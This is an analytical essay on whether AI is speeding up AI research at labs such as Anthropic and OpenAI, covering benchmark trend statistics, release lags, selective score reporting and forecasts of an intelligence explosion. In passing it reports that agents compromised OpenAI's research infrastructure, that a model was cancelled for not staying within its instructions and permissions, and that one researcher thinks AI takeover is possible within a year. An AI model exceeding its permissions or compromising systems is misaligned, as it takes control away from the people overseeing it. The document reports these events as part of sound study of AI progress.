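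margin on slope = 5 / √(Σ(t − t̄)²)

Here *t* is each model's release date in years and *t̄* is the average date. The margin shrinks quickly as the dates spread out:

| Models since the jump | Months covered | Margin on slope (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | ±21 |
| 4 | 6 | ±13 |
| 5 | 8 | ±9 |
| 7 | 12 | ±6 |
| 9 | 16 | ±4 |

To tell a doubled pace from the old one, Anthropic needs to detect a difference of 13.6 points a year. It has about an even chance of doing so with four models and a good chance with five. The four models in the table of predictions, from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1, cover less than five months, and the margin is about ±17. If the errors of the four scores are similar, they partly cancel and the real margin is smaller. Even so, an outsider could accept every score and still reasonably doubt that the pace had returned to normal.

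A smaller speed-up is much harder to detect. If AI made progress 1.3 times as fast, the slope would rise by about 4 points a year, and even nine models over 16 months would give only a 50% chance of detecting it.

A change of pace is easier to find in hindsight. Ho and colleagues' paper on the April 2024 speed-up came out a year and a half later and used models from many companies. That delay hardly matters for history, but Anthropic wants a warning early in a feedback loop. If Anthropic's pace doubled and the company took eight months to notice, it would already have made sixteen months of progress at the old rate. Its internal measures might react sooner, but Anthropic says they lag too, and that a very recent acceleration would be hard to see in them.

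### Steady progress with AI's help

All of this assumes that AI-driven acceleration would eventually bend the line. Anthropic's argument that it can rule out an AI effect when the overall pace is steady depends on the same assumption. It holds only if progress without AI would have continued at its old pace. If that pace was falling, AI could have made up the difference:

| Situation | Pace without AI | AI's multiplier | Observed pace | Slope ratio |
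|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 13.6 | 1 | 13.6 | 1 |
| Ideas get harder to find | 9.1 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 1 |
| Computing growth slows too | 6.8 | 2 | 13.6 | 1 |
| More staff and chips, no AI effect | 27.2 | 1 | 27.2 | 2 |

The first three rows look identical on Anthropic's chart, even though AI has doubled the pace in the third. The last row looks like the acceleration that Anthropic is worried about, but AI did not contribute to it.

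This possibility is plausible. In the earlier example of a speed-up that fades, the pace would halve in about eleven months if research inputs stopped growing. By then, AI would have to double research output to keep the pace steady.

Anthropic's description of its research fits this pattern better than its argument does. The September system card says that internal use of AI has been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". If progress would have slowed without AI, then AI is making it faster than it would otherwise be, even though the trend line is straight.

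The disagreement is partly about what "doubled" means. Two years of progress in one year suggests a comparison with past progress, which a capability index allows. Anthropic also says it cares about how much the model itself contributes to the pace, which requires a comparison with the same company in the same year without AI. The two comparisons give the same answer only if nothing else that affects the pace has changed.

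In practice, the argument is still useful against a full doubling. If AI had doubled Anthropic's pace without steepening the benchmark trend, all the other causes of progress together must have become half as effective. That seems unlikely while the company was hiring rapidly and the industry's computing power was growing several-fold a year, unless ideas were getting harder to find very quickly. A multiplier of 1.3 would be much harder to detect, because the pace without AI would only have to fall by 23% to offset it.

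Anthropic could improve the test without revealing any research methods. It knows how much computing power went into each model, so it could subtract the estimated contribution of computing from each gain in the AECI and publish the slope of the rest. If that slope rose while the overall slope stayed steady, it would mean that research was speeding up while growth in computing slowed, which the overall slope alone would hide. The adjusted slope still wouldn't separate AI's contribution to research from that of a larger staff, or show how much harder ideas had become to find.

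## Delay and selection between internal models and published scores

A public trend line plots each model by the date its score was published, not the date the lab first had the capability. The time between these dates is the release lag. If this lag changes, the public trend can speed up or slow down even though research inside the lab continues at the same pace.

### How long labs held their models in 2026

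| Model | Internal evidence | Release or announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24: staff start using an early version | April 7, for selected partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | By August 7: signs of critical cyber capabilities | September 3, in stages |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By late September: internal tests | None |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July: training ends | None by November 5 |

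Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview after a 24-hour alignment review, the first it had held before internal use of a model. It published the model's scores 42 days later but never made the model generally available because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. On June 9, 15 weeks after staff gained access, Anthropic released the model's successor in two forms: Fable 5 for general use, with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 for trusted partners. This was the first time the public could use a Mythos-class model. The delay in access matters for measurement because outside testers can't check a developer's scores without access to the model.

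OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to customers in stages. It first limited the model to businesses so they could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a release first to customers in OpenAI's Daybreak program, then to a select group, and then to paying users more broadly.

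OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, 2026). The company dropped the model in late September because it did not reliably stay within its instructions and permissions. OpenAI launched its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Anyone who follows only launches would see two Astra models released 75 days apart and miss GPT-6.1.

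Anthropic had at least three unreleased models by the autumn. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them by the codenames METR received: Model 2, which finished training in July; Model 3, which finished in August to September; and Model 4, which finished in September to October. Model 2 finished training more than three months before METR published its assessment on November 5.

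In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence. But if AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October, part of the effect came from models the public could not test.

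The table doesn't show whether lags are getting longer. It has only four cases, and the internal dates mark different events.

### Finished models and early checkpoints

A model inside a lab may be an unfinished or test version rather than a finished product that the lab is holding back. Labs save snapshots, called checkpoints, during training, and an early checkpoint can be much weaker than the final model. Labs also make variants for testing, such as Anthropic's "helpful only" versions, which have no safeguards.

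Mixing up checkpoints has already confused comparisons of Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some testers had used an earlier internal checkpoint that scored close to GPT-5.5, so people who relied on their results reasonably concluded that the two models were about equal.

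The length of the lag also depends on which checkpoint is measured. Staff had some version of Mythos Preview for 42 days before the announcement, but they probably had one as capable as the April version for less time, because Anthropic was still improving the model. Dating the April scores to February 24 would make Anthropic's internal progress look faster than it was.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra but cancelled the release because of the model's behaviour, which makes it a clearer case of a model held back than Model 2. Model 2 had finished training, but a lab can also train a model to try out a method, with no intention of selling it. Such a model still matters for research speed if researchers use it or learn from it.

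Some capabilities become public without a score. On November 9, the startup Physical Superintelligence published a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computing. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that the startup credited an undisclosed Anthropic model running inside the startup's own system, and that Anthropic would not say whether the model was Fable 5.2. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the same day, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists work the model did before release, including converting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check in 30 hours of work. These results show that a capability existed before the launch, but they can't be placed on a trend line because no earlier model has a comparable result and readers don't know how many attempts failed.

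### What a changing lag does to the trend

Let *C(t)* be a lab's internal capability at time *t*, and *L(t)* the lag of the scores that come out at that time. The published score is then:

P(t) = C(t − L(t))

Differentiating with the chain rule gives:

published slope = internal slope × (1 − rate of change of the lag)

The internal slope here is measured at the earlier time, *t − L(t)*. If the lag is constant, its rate of change is zero, so when progress is steady, published scores rise at the same rate as internal ones, but later.

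In the following invented example, the lab gains one point every month. Its lag grows from two months to six over a year and then returns to two:

| Month | Internal capability | Lag in months | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| 6 | 106 | 4 | 102 |
| 12 | 112 | 6 | 106 |
| 13 | 113 | 2 | 111 |

The publication lag grows by four months over the first year, so published scores rise by 8 points while the lab gains 12. Published scores then rise by 5 points in one month, with 1 point from that month's progress and 4 from progress that the longer lag had hidden. An observer might report a slowdown and then a breakthrough, although the lab's pace never changed.

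At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, the four hidden months of progress would amount to 4.7 points. The Mythos Preview jump equals about five months of progress, so a shorter lag alone could explain it only if Anthropic's earlier models had a release lag at least five months longer than Mythos Preview's.

A lag that shrinks gradually looks like faster research. If it fell from six months to two over a year, the ratio of the published slope to the internal slope would be 1.33, even if research had not accelerated.

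Even with a constant lag of three months, published scores can't reflect a speedup in research until three months after it happens. The speedup also widens the gap between internal and published scores, from 3.5 points at a pace of 14 points a year to 7 points at twice that pace.

The delay between internal models and published scores probably varies, because labs have reason to delay their most capable models. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its jump in cyber capabilities, and OpenAI added security requirements for Astra for a similar reason. If labs delay their biggest advances the longest, published scores will be furthest behind internal models when progress is fastest.

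Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 reported that progress had become 1.7 times as fast. METR estimated 1.9 times, and Infobae reports that METR attributes the difference to the unreleased models it included. If both figures use the same earlier pace, the published slope was roughly 11% below the internal one. A lag growing by 1.3 months a year would produce that difference, as would a constant lag if the internal pace was still rising.

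The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate, which has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs.

The internal models may matter more for the shape of the trend. TheZvi argues that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace, but that the internal models rule this out. The internal models do weaken the case for a single jump, which rested on Anthropic's scores up to September. But they come at the end of the record, where a few scores have the most influence on a fitted line.

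### Which scores developers publish

Developers choose which results to publish and when. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025, 231 in total. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. A few were common, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

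Such variety makes it harder to compare companies, because a test that only one developer reports gives no scores for anyone else's models. Baack and colleagues argue that developers use benchmarks more to tell a story of progress than as standard measurements. Their count is good evidence that announcements are hard to compare but weaker evidence of the motive, since developers may also switch tests when the old ones are saturated. The study left out system cards and other technical documents, so a score missing from an announcement may still be public.

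Selective reporting can mislead readers even if every number is correct. Suppose a new model's gains over its predecessor on ten tests are −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 points, an average of 2. An announcement with only the four largest gains would show an average of 5. A capability index based on selected scores would overrate the model too. If developers were always equally selective, every model's score would be inflated by a similar amount and the index's slope would stay about right. If they became more selective, the index would rise too fast. Baack and colleagues covered only one year, so we can't tell from their data whether developers are becoming more selective.

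The individual scores seem mostly accurate. Epoch AI compared reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs for eight models, one from each developer, and found no statistically significant differences. GPT-5, for example, had a reported score of 85.7% and scored 84.5% in Epoch AI's run. The largest difference was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

This check would catch only large exaggerations. Given Epoch AI's margins of error, a difference had to exceed roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Developers had reported their own scores in seven cases. Six of those scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and across all seven the developers' scores were an average of 1.1 points higher. Chance could easily produce such a difference, but so could slightly favourable test settings. The check also covers one well-known test that anyone can repeat, where a developer would have little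 to gain from a false score.

Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model, illustrates how hard it is to detect selection from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the new model with its rivals and Anthropic's earlier models on 14 benchmarks. The new model comes first on 12, and on a thirteenth by one of two scoring methods. Selective reporting and a better model would both produce such a table. The table also mixes the two versions. Most results are for Fable with its safeguards on, which can lower a score by blocking part of a task. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. On the cybersecurity tests, Anthropic shows only the Mythos results.

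Labs also choose how to describe their own pace. Anthropic's public risk report in August put AI's speed-up of its research below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR, which read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close to two that estimate was, and they had to wait almost four months after July 15 for METR's view.

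### Public and private tests

If developers train on leaked questions, public tests should overstate their models' ability more than private tests do. One way to check for this is to compare how far open models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones on public and private tests. The lag at each score level is the time from when the first closed model reaches it to when the first open model does.

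By this measure, open models in 2026 were about 4 to 6 months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Public tests therefore seem to understate the gap by about four months. Part of the difference may arise because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host open models, and faulty hosting can lower the models' scores. Some of the private tests are also not fully private.

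The comparison can't measure how much public tests overstate the abilities of closed frontier models, because any inflation that affects both groups equally cancels out. As with selective reporting, steady inflation would raise the level of the public trend, and growing inflation would make it steeper.

### A pause that public scores did not show

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down a service that its training runs depended on. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, it further restricted Astra because of evidence about the model's cyber capabilities.

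In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, according to OpenAI. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. Astra-class models therefore went from about a quarter of the total to about a tenth, while the total fell by about 2%. The figures cover only the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, and they don't show whether the work on other models was equally valuable. Still, they suggest that restricting one model mostly moves computing power elsewhere in the lab.

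The total also doesn't show how the chips were used. Most of the Astra computing between July 20 and August 6 went to testing safety and security improvements. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors. It also says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

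No public score could show these changes as they happened. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra 27 days after the August restrictions, and its scores reflected months of earlier work. A delayed training run affects a later model, whose score may arrive months after the delay. Even then, if progress runs at 14 ECI points a year, a complete two-week halt would lower that score by only about half a point, far too little to detect in a single model. Public scores could not show the autumn pause either. OpenAI had again stopped training its most capable systems, and it had only recently resumed when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg.

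A longer interruption would eventually lower the published trend, but outsiders might misread the cause, because safety work can both slow research and delay the release of finished models. Research that runs a third slower for a year lowers the published slope as much as a release lag that grows from two months to six over that year. The difference appears later, because shortening the lag immediately restores points that were delayed but not points that slower research never produced. Labs could help outsiders tell the two apart sooner by publishing, with each score, the date when staff first used that version of the model.

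## What the mismatch does to forecasts of rapid or sudden progress

Public benchmark scores arrive late and don't separate research from other causes of progress, but they go back years. Most evidence about research speed inside the labs dates from 2026. The best-known forecasters began to combine the two that year, and their predicted dates changed substantially.

### From a measurement to a date

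The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, maintains a model that uses measurements of AI to forecast the timing of AI progress. It tracks capability through effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI model, adjusted upward for better algorithms. If a new method trains an equally good AI model with half the chips, a given number of chips provides twice the effective compute.

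The model first projects how fast effective compute will grow, based on trends in chips, staff and AI's help with research. It then estimates when effective compute will be high enough for an automated coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. After that point, it simulates how AI improves at picking promising experiments (research taste) and how faster research further increases effective compute.

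Nobody knows how much effective compute an automated coder needs, so the forecasters infer it from a trend they can measure. They originally used METR's time horizon, but they admit it isn't clear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more anchors, coding uplift and revenue.

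Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading labs. In the simplest version of this method, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts that level at 20×:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂(19 / (uplift today − 1))

His median estimates are an uplift of 2× in August 2026 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 21 months, or May 2028. Other inputs from the same discussion give very different dates:

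| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04×, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | Spring 2030 | Spring 2029 |
| 2×, his median | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4×, Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The lower bound comes from METR's trial of developers in late 2025. Two forecasters using the same formula can therefore disagree by three years if one trusts that trial and the other trusts the staff survey.

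The doubling time is even less reliable. It draws on two different Anthropic surveys, seven months apart, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25× to 4×. The earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, and the later one is a geometric mean. The AI Futures Project argues that overconfident staff would not distort the trend much unless their overconfidence had grown. But even constant overconfidence could matter, depending on its form. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5 in both surveys, as developers in METR's first trial did, the true figures would be 0.83× and 2.7×. The first figure would then represent a slowdown, and the formula could not produce a doubling time.

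For the revenue anchor, the forecasters assume that a leading lab's annualized revenue will keep rising tenfold for every 15 ECI points. They then guess how much the lab would be earning when it gets an automated coder. Revenue is harder to inflate than a test score because customers pay for work that is useful to them. But it can rise for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a lab using more of its chips to serve customers.

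All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs himself, and the group concedes that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### What moved the dates in 2026

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group had switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added three recent models. Both forecasters also shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, which had been 5.5 months, to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo (2026) also cut the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because he was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

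Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour, which allows a rough estimate of how much these changes matter. At 2,000 working hours a year, a three-year horizon is about 12.5 doublings away, or 69 months at the old pace. A one-year horizon is 11 doublings away, or 44 months at the new pace. Most of the difference comes from the shorter doubling time. Forty-four months would run to late 2029, but the full model gives earlier dates because it includes AI speeding up research along the way.

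The August dates were only slightly earlier. On November 5, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Its tentative guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration mattered more for the forecasts. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Lorica adds that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

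Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it multiplies the speed by 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029. The new forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

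The group reached its dates by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7× AI speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

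These routes are not independent, because they rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. A mistake about one company would shift several of them together. Anthropic's automation levels may also not keep rising at a constant rate.

The February date needs particular caution. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to an AI speed-up of 1.7× by November. To raise 4% to 50%, the new evidence has to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. METR's estimate is hardly that strong by itself, because METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3× to 3×. By the same 80% rule, AI's part would be between 1.2× and 2.4×. The low end of that range fits Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for the year, which Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as 1.15× to 1.3×.

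Lifland and colleagues instead think the model's 4% was too low. They looked for what had gone wrong but could not reach a firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match an AI speed-up of 1.2× in May, the predicted date moved later, because those runs speed up less steeply than most of the runs that match only the November figure.

METR is less sure than the headlines suggested. Infobae reports that METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. However, METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

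### When progress speeds itself up

A speed-up of 1.7× does not by itself mean that AI progress will keep accelerating. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) works out when it would, for an imagined lab where AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Better software gives the lab the equivalent of a larger or more capable workforce, which finds more improvements, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

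They measure which effect is stronger with *r*, the number of times software capacity doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of capacity takes less time than the one before, and if it is below 1, progress slows down.

The arithmetic is short. One doubling of capacity requires 1/*r* doublings of cumulative effort, so the effort needed grows by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) from one doubling to the next. Meanwhile, the AI workforce has doubled. Therefore:

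next doubling time / last doubling time = 2^(1/r) / 2

Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days:

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 30 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 30 days | 4.8 days |
| All five | 300 days | 150 days | 73 days |

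Taken literally, the formula for *r* = 3 gives infinite progress in under three months, which is impossible. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to bring *r* down eventually, but they don't know how much progress would come first. Even in the column for *r* = 0.7, capacity grows about 30-fold in the first year, and the systems would already be able to do all AI research. They consider that growth roughly comparable to today's pace when hardware growth is included.

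They judge that *r* is probably above 1, because software seems to have improved faster than research effort has grown. Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency leave room for doubt. If research inputs triple each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the published efficiency gains of 2.5×, 3× and 10× a year imply an *r* of about 0.8, exactly 1 and 2.1, respectively. A forecast can therefore show either a fizzle or an explosion, depending on which estimate it uses. Efficiency leaves out some improvements in what AI can do, so the true *r* may be somewhat higher.

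The loop could slow even when *r* is above 1, because experiments compete for a fixed number of chips and training each new model takes time. Eth and Davidson think more efficient experiments and training runs could plausibly get around both limits. The estimates of how well labour can replace chips are too weak to confirm or refute this.

Labs in 2026 had not reached the starting point of this argument, because people still set the direction and did much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that the feedback loops were getting stronger but could not yet sustain themselves. Naam argued that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, this implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2. An outside improvement of 1% would then grow to between 1.1% and 1.25% through repeated feedback and level off.

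METR's later estimate doesn't refute that, because it describes how much AI helps now, while the loop's strength depends on how much *more* AI helps after each improvement. If a lab's AI speeds up progress by 1.7× and then gets no better at research, the lab works faster but there is no explosion. The rise from 1.2× in May to 1.7× in November is more relevant and more worrying, but both estimates are uncertain.

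### Three ways the forecast can go

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a public index stands at 160 and has been rising by 14 points a year. A forecaster believes that a lab can automate its research when its models reach 188. At the old pace, that is two years away. A year later, the forecaster looks at the latest public score and extends the past year's slope:

| What happened during the year | Public score | Real research capability | Forecast time left | Actual time left |
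|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores outran research | 181 | 174 | 4 months | 12 months |
| Research outran public scores | 174 | 181 | 12 months | 4 months |
| Both rose together | 181 | 181 | 4 months | 4 months |

Labs can push scores ahead of research by training on tasks that resemble the tests, which makes the forecast eight months too early. Research gets ahead of public scores when a lab keeps its best models private for longer. That year then looks normal to the forecaster, and the warning comes eight months late. Both errors are the same size, but a government that expects twelve months and gets four is much worse off than one that prepares too soon.

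The public score can't tell the forecaster whether a rise to 181 is real. Other evidence could:

| Evidence | Scores outran research | Research outran public scores | Both rose together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a fixed set of real lab tasks | Improves more slowly than scores | Improves faster than public scores | Keeps pace with scores |
| Time from first internal use to release | Steady | Growing | Steady |
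| Computing needed for the same real capability | Falls at the old rate | Falls faster | Falls faster |

Another possible measure is perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text. Lower is better. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and asked other labs to do the same. Unlike a benchmark, perplexity doesn't run out of hard questions. But it falls when a lab uses more chips, so outsiders would also need to know how much computing power the lab used.

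### Which case 2026 resembles

OpenAI's newest data on real research tasks, in its follow-up report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, help with part of the answer. OpenAI estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own, grouped by how long a person would need. The horizons below are a rough calculation from those rates, using METR's formula and the middle of each time range:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
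|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October matches Naam's figure and has barely grown. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, with a doubling time of about five months, compared with about four on METR's tests. The agents progressed much faster on long tasks than Naam's preferred measure suggests, although they are still unreliable on short ones.

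The calculation fits each curve to only two numbers, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. Still, on this evidence, tests overstate the length of task AI can handle in a lab much more than they overstate how fast that length is growing.

How much this delays a forecast depends on the size of the gap. At four months per doubling, the factor of 33 that Naam found for OpenAI would mean a delay of 20 months, and he says the gap is widening. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, compares METR's suite with randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. It finds a gap of only a factor of two or three, which would mean a delay of four to six months, and no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. Naam measures at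 80% success, where the lab data have hardly changed, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents do as much work as ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question is hypothetical, but to answer it researchers have to weigh AI against something they value, which they don't have to do when simply asked to estimate a multiplier.

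That answer is hard to reconcile with the forecasts based on METR's report. AI that makes people only 1.7 times as productive can hardly speed up overall progress by 1.7×, because chips and waiting also limit progress. A progress multiplier of 1.7 requires a productivity uplift of nearly 4 by Greenblatt's estimate of how uplift turns into progress, and about 17 by Anthropic's. Either Anthropic gets far more from AI than OpenAI does, or at least one of the figures is badly wrong.

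Anthropic's public risk report in August put AI's effect below a doubling. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator, but the public did not learn this until November.

In 2026, test scores made AI look closer to doing a researcher's job than it was, while public information about Anthropic made the change in pace look smaller than it was. A forecaster can't assume that these errors cancel, because the first concerns how far AI still has to go and the second concerns how fast it is getting there.

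### Rapid and sudden progress

Progress is rapid if capability rises steeply, and discontinuous if one step is far larger than the earlier trend would predict. The explosion Eth and Davidson describe is not discontinuous. In the example with *r* = 3, software improves a little every day.

Progress could still look sudden from outside, because the public sees it only when a lab releases something. OpenAI launched its last two Astra models 75 days apart. Five doublings take 73 days in the same example, so a lab could release one ordinary model and have 32 times the software capacity by its next launch.

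A sudden public jump can also come from a delayed release or a human breakthrough, without a feedback loop. Dates of internal use would show that a release was delayed, and after a breakthrough, later models would return to the earlier rate of progress. With a feedback loop, the gains keep growing from one development cycle to the next, even after adjusting for extra chips and staff. The size of the first jump is very little help in telling these causes apart, so the scores of unreleased models are valuable because they show the steps between launches.

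### How earlier forecasts did

The AI 2027 scenario made enough numerical predictions to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They got that figure by averaging across categories. Averaging individual predictions instead gave 75%, and the median of the individual predictions was 84%. By August, with newer data, the group put the pace at 70% to 90%.

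The group's measure of how much AI speeds up software research was far behind its other measures. The group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start, which made reality look further behind schedule. Three months later, after METR's report, it calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may have risen sharply over the summer, but the reversal also shows that nobody had measured the speed-up well, even though the scenario's later stages depend on it.

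Other forecasters made the opposite error and underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, asked its panel to predict the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. AI had nearly reached the predicted value by May. Redwood Research's post describes a similar mistake. Its author had expected time horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as those on METR's suite, but now estimates that they are about 20 times as long.

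Forecasters underestimated performance on checkable tasks, but AI 2027 overestimated the general pace of progress. Lifland's experience also suggests some caution about precise models. An earlier version of the model predicted December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. He distrusted it and guessed 2030, and in August 2026 he still thought his guess looked better.

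Some people who doubt the AI Futures dates now also expect very fast progress. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

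Naam, who expects slower progress, objects that forecasts of rapid progress imply AI will complete years-long tasks by itself next year, while the agents in OpenAI's and Google's records are dependable only for minutes. He uses little data from Anthropic because, he says, the company hasn't published anything as detailed. The forecasts of rapid progress, however, rely heavily on METR's study of Anthropic. The two sides are therefore partly describing different companies, and comparable data from all three would reduce the disagreement more than another extrapolation from public scores.

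Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI", roughly a system that matches the best human experts in most fields, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes this prediction specific enough to test and argues that it probably won't come true.
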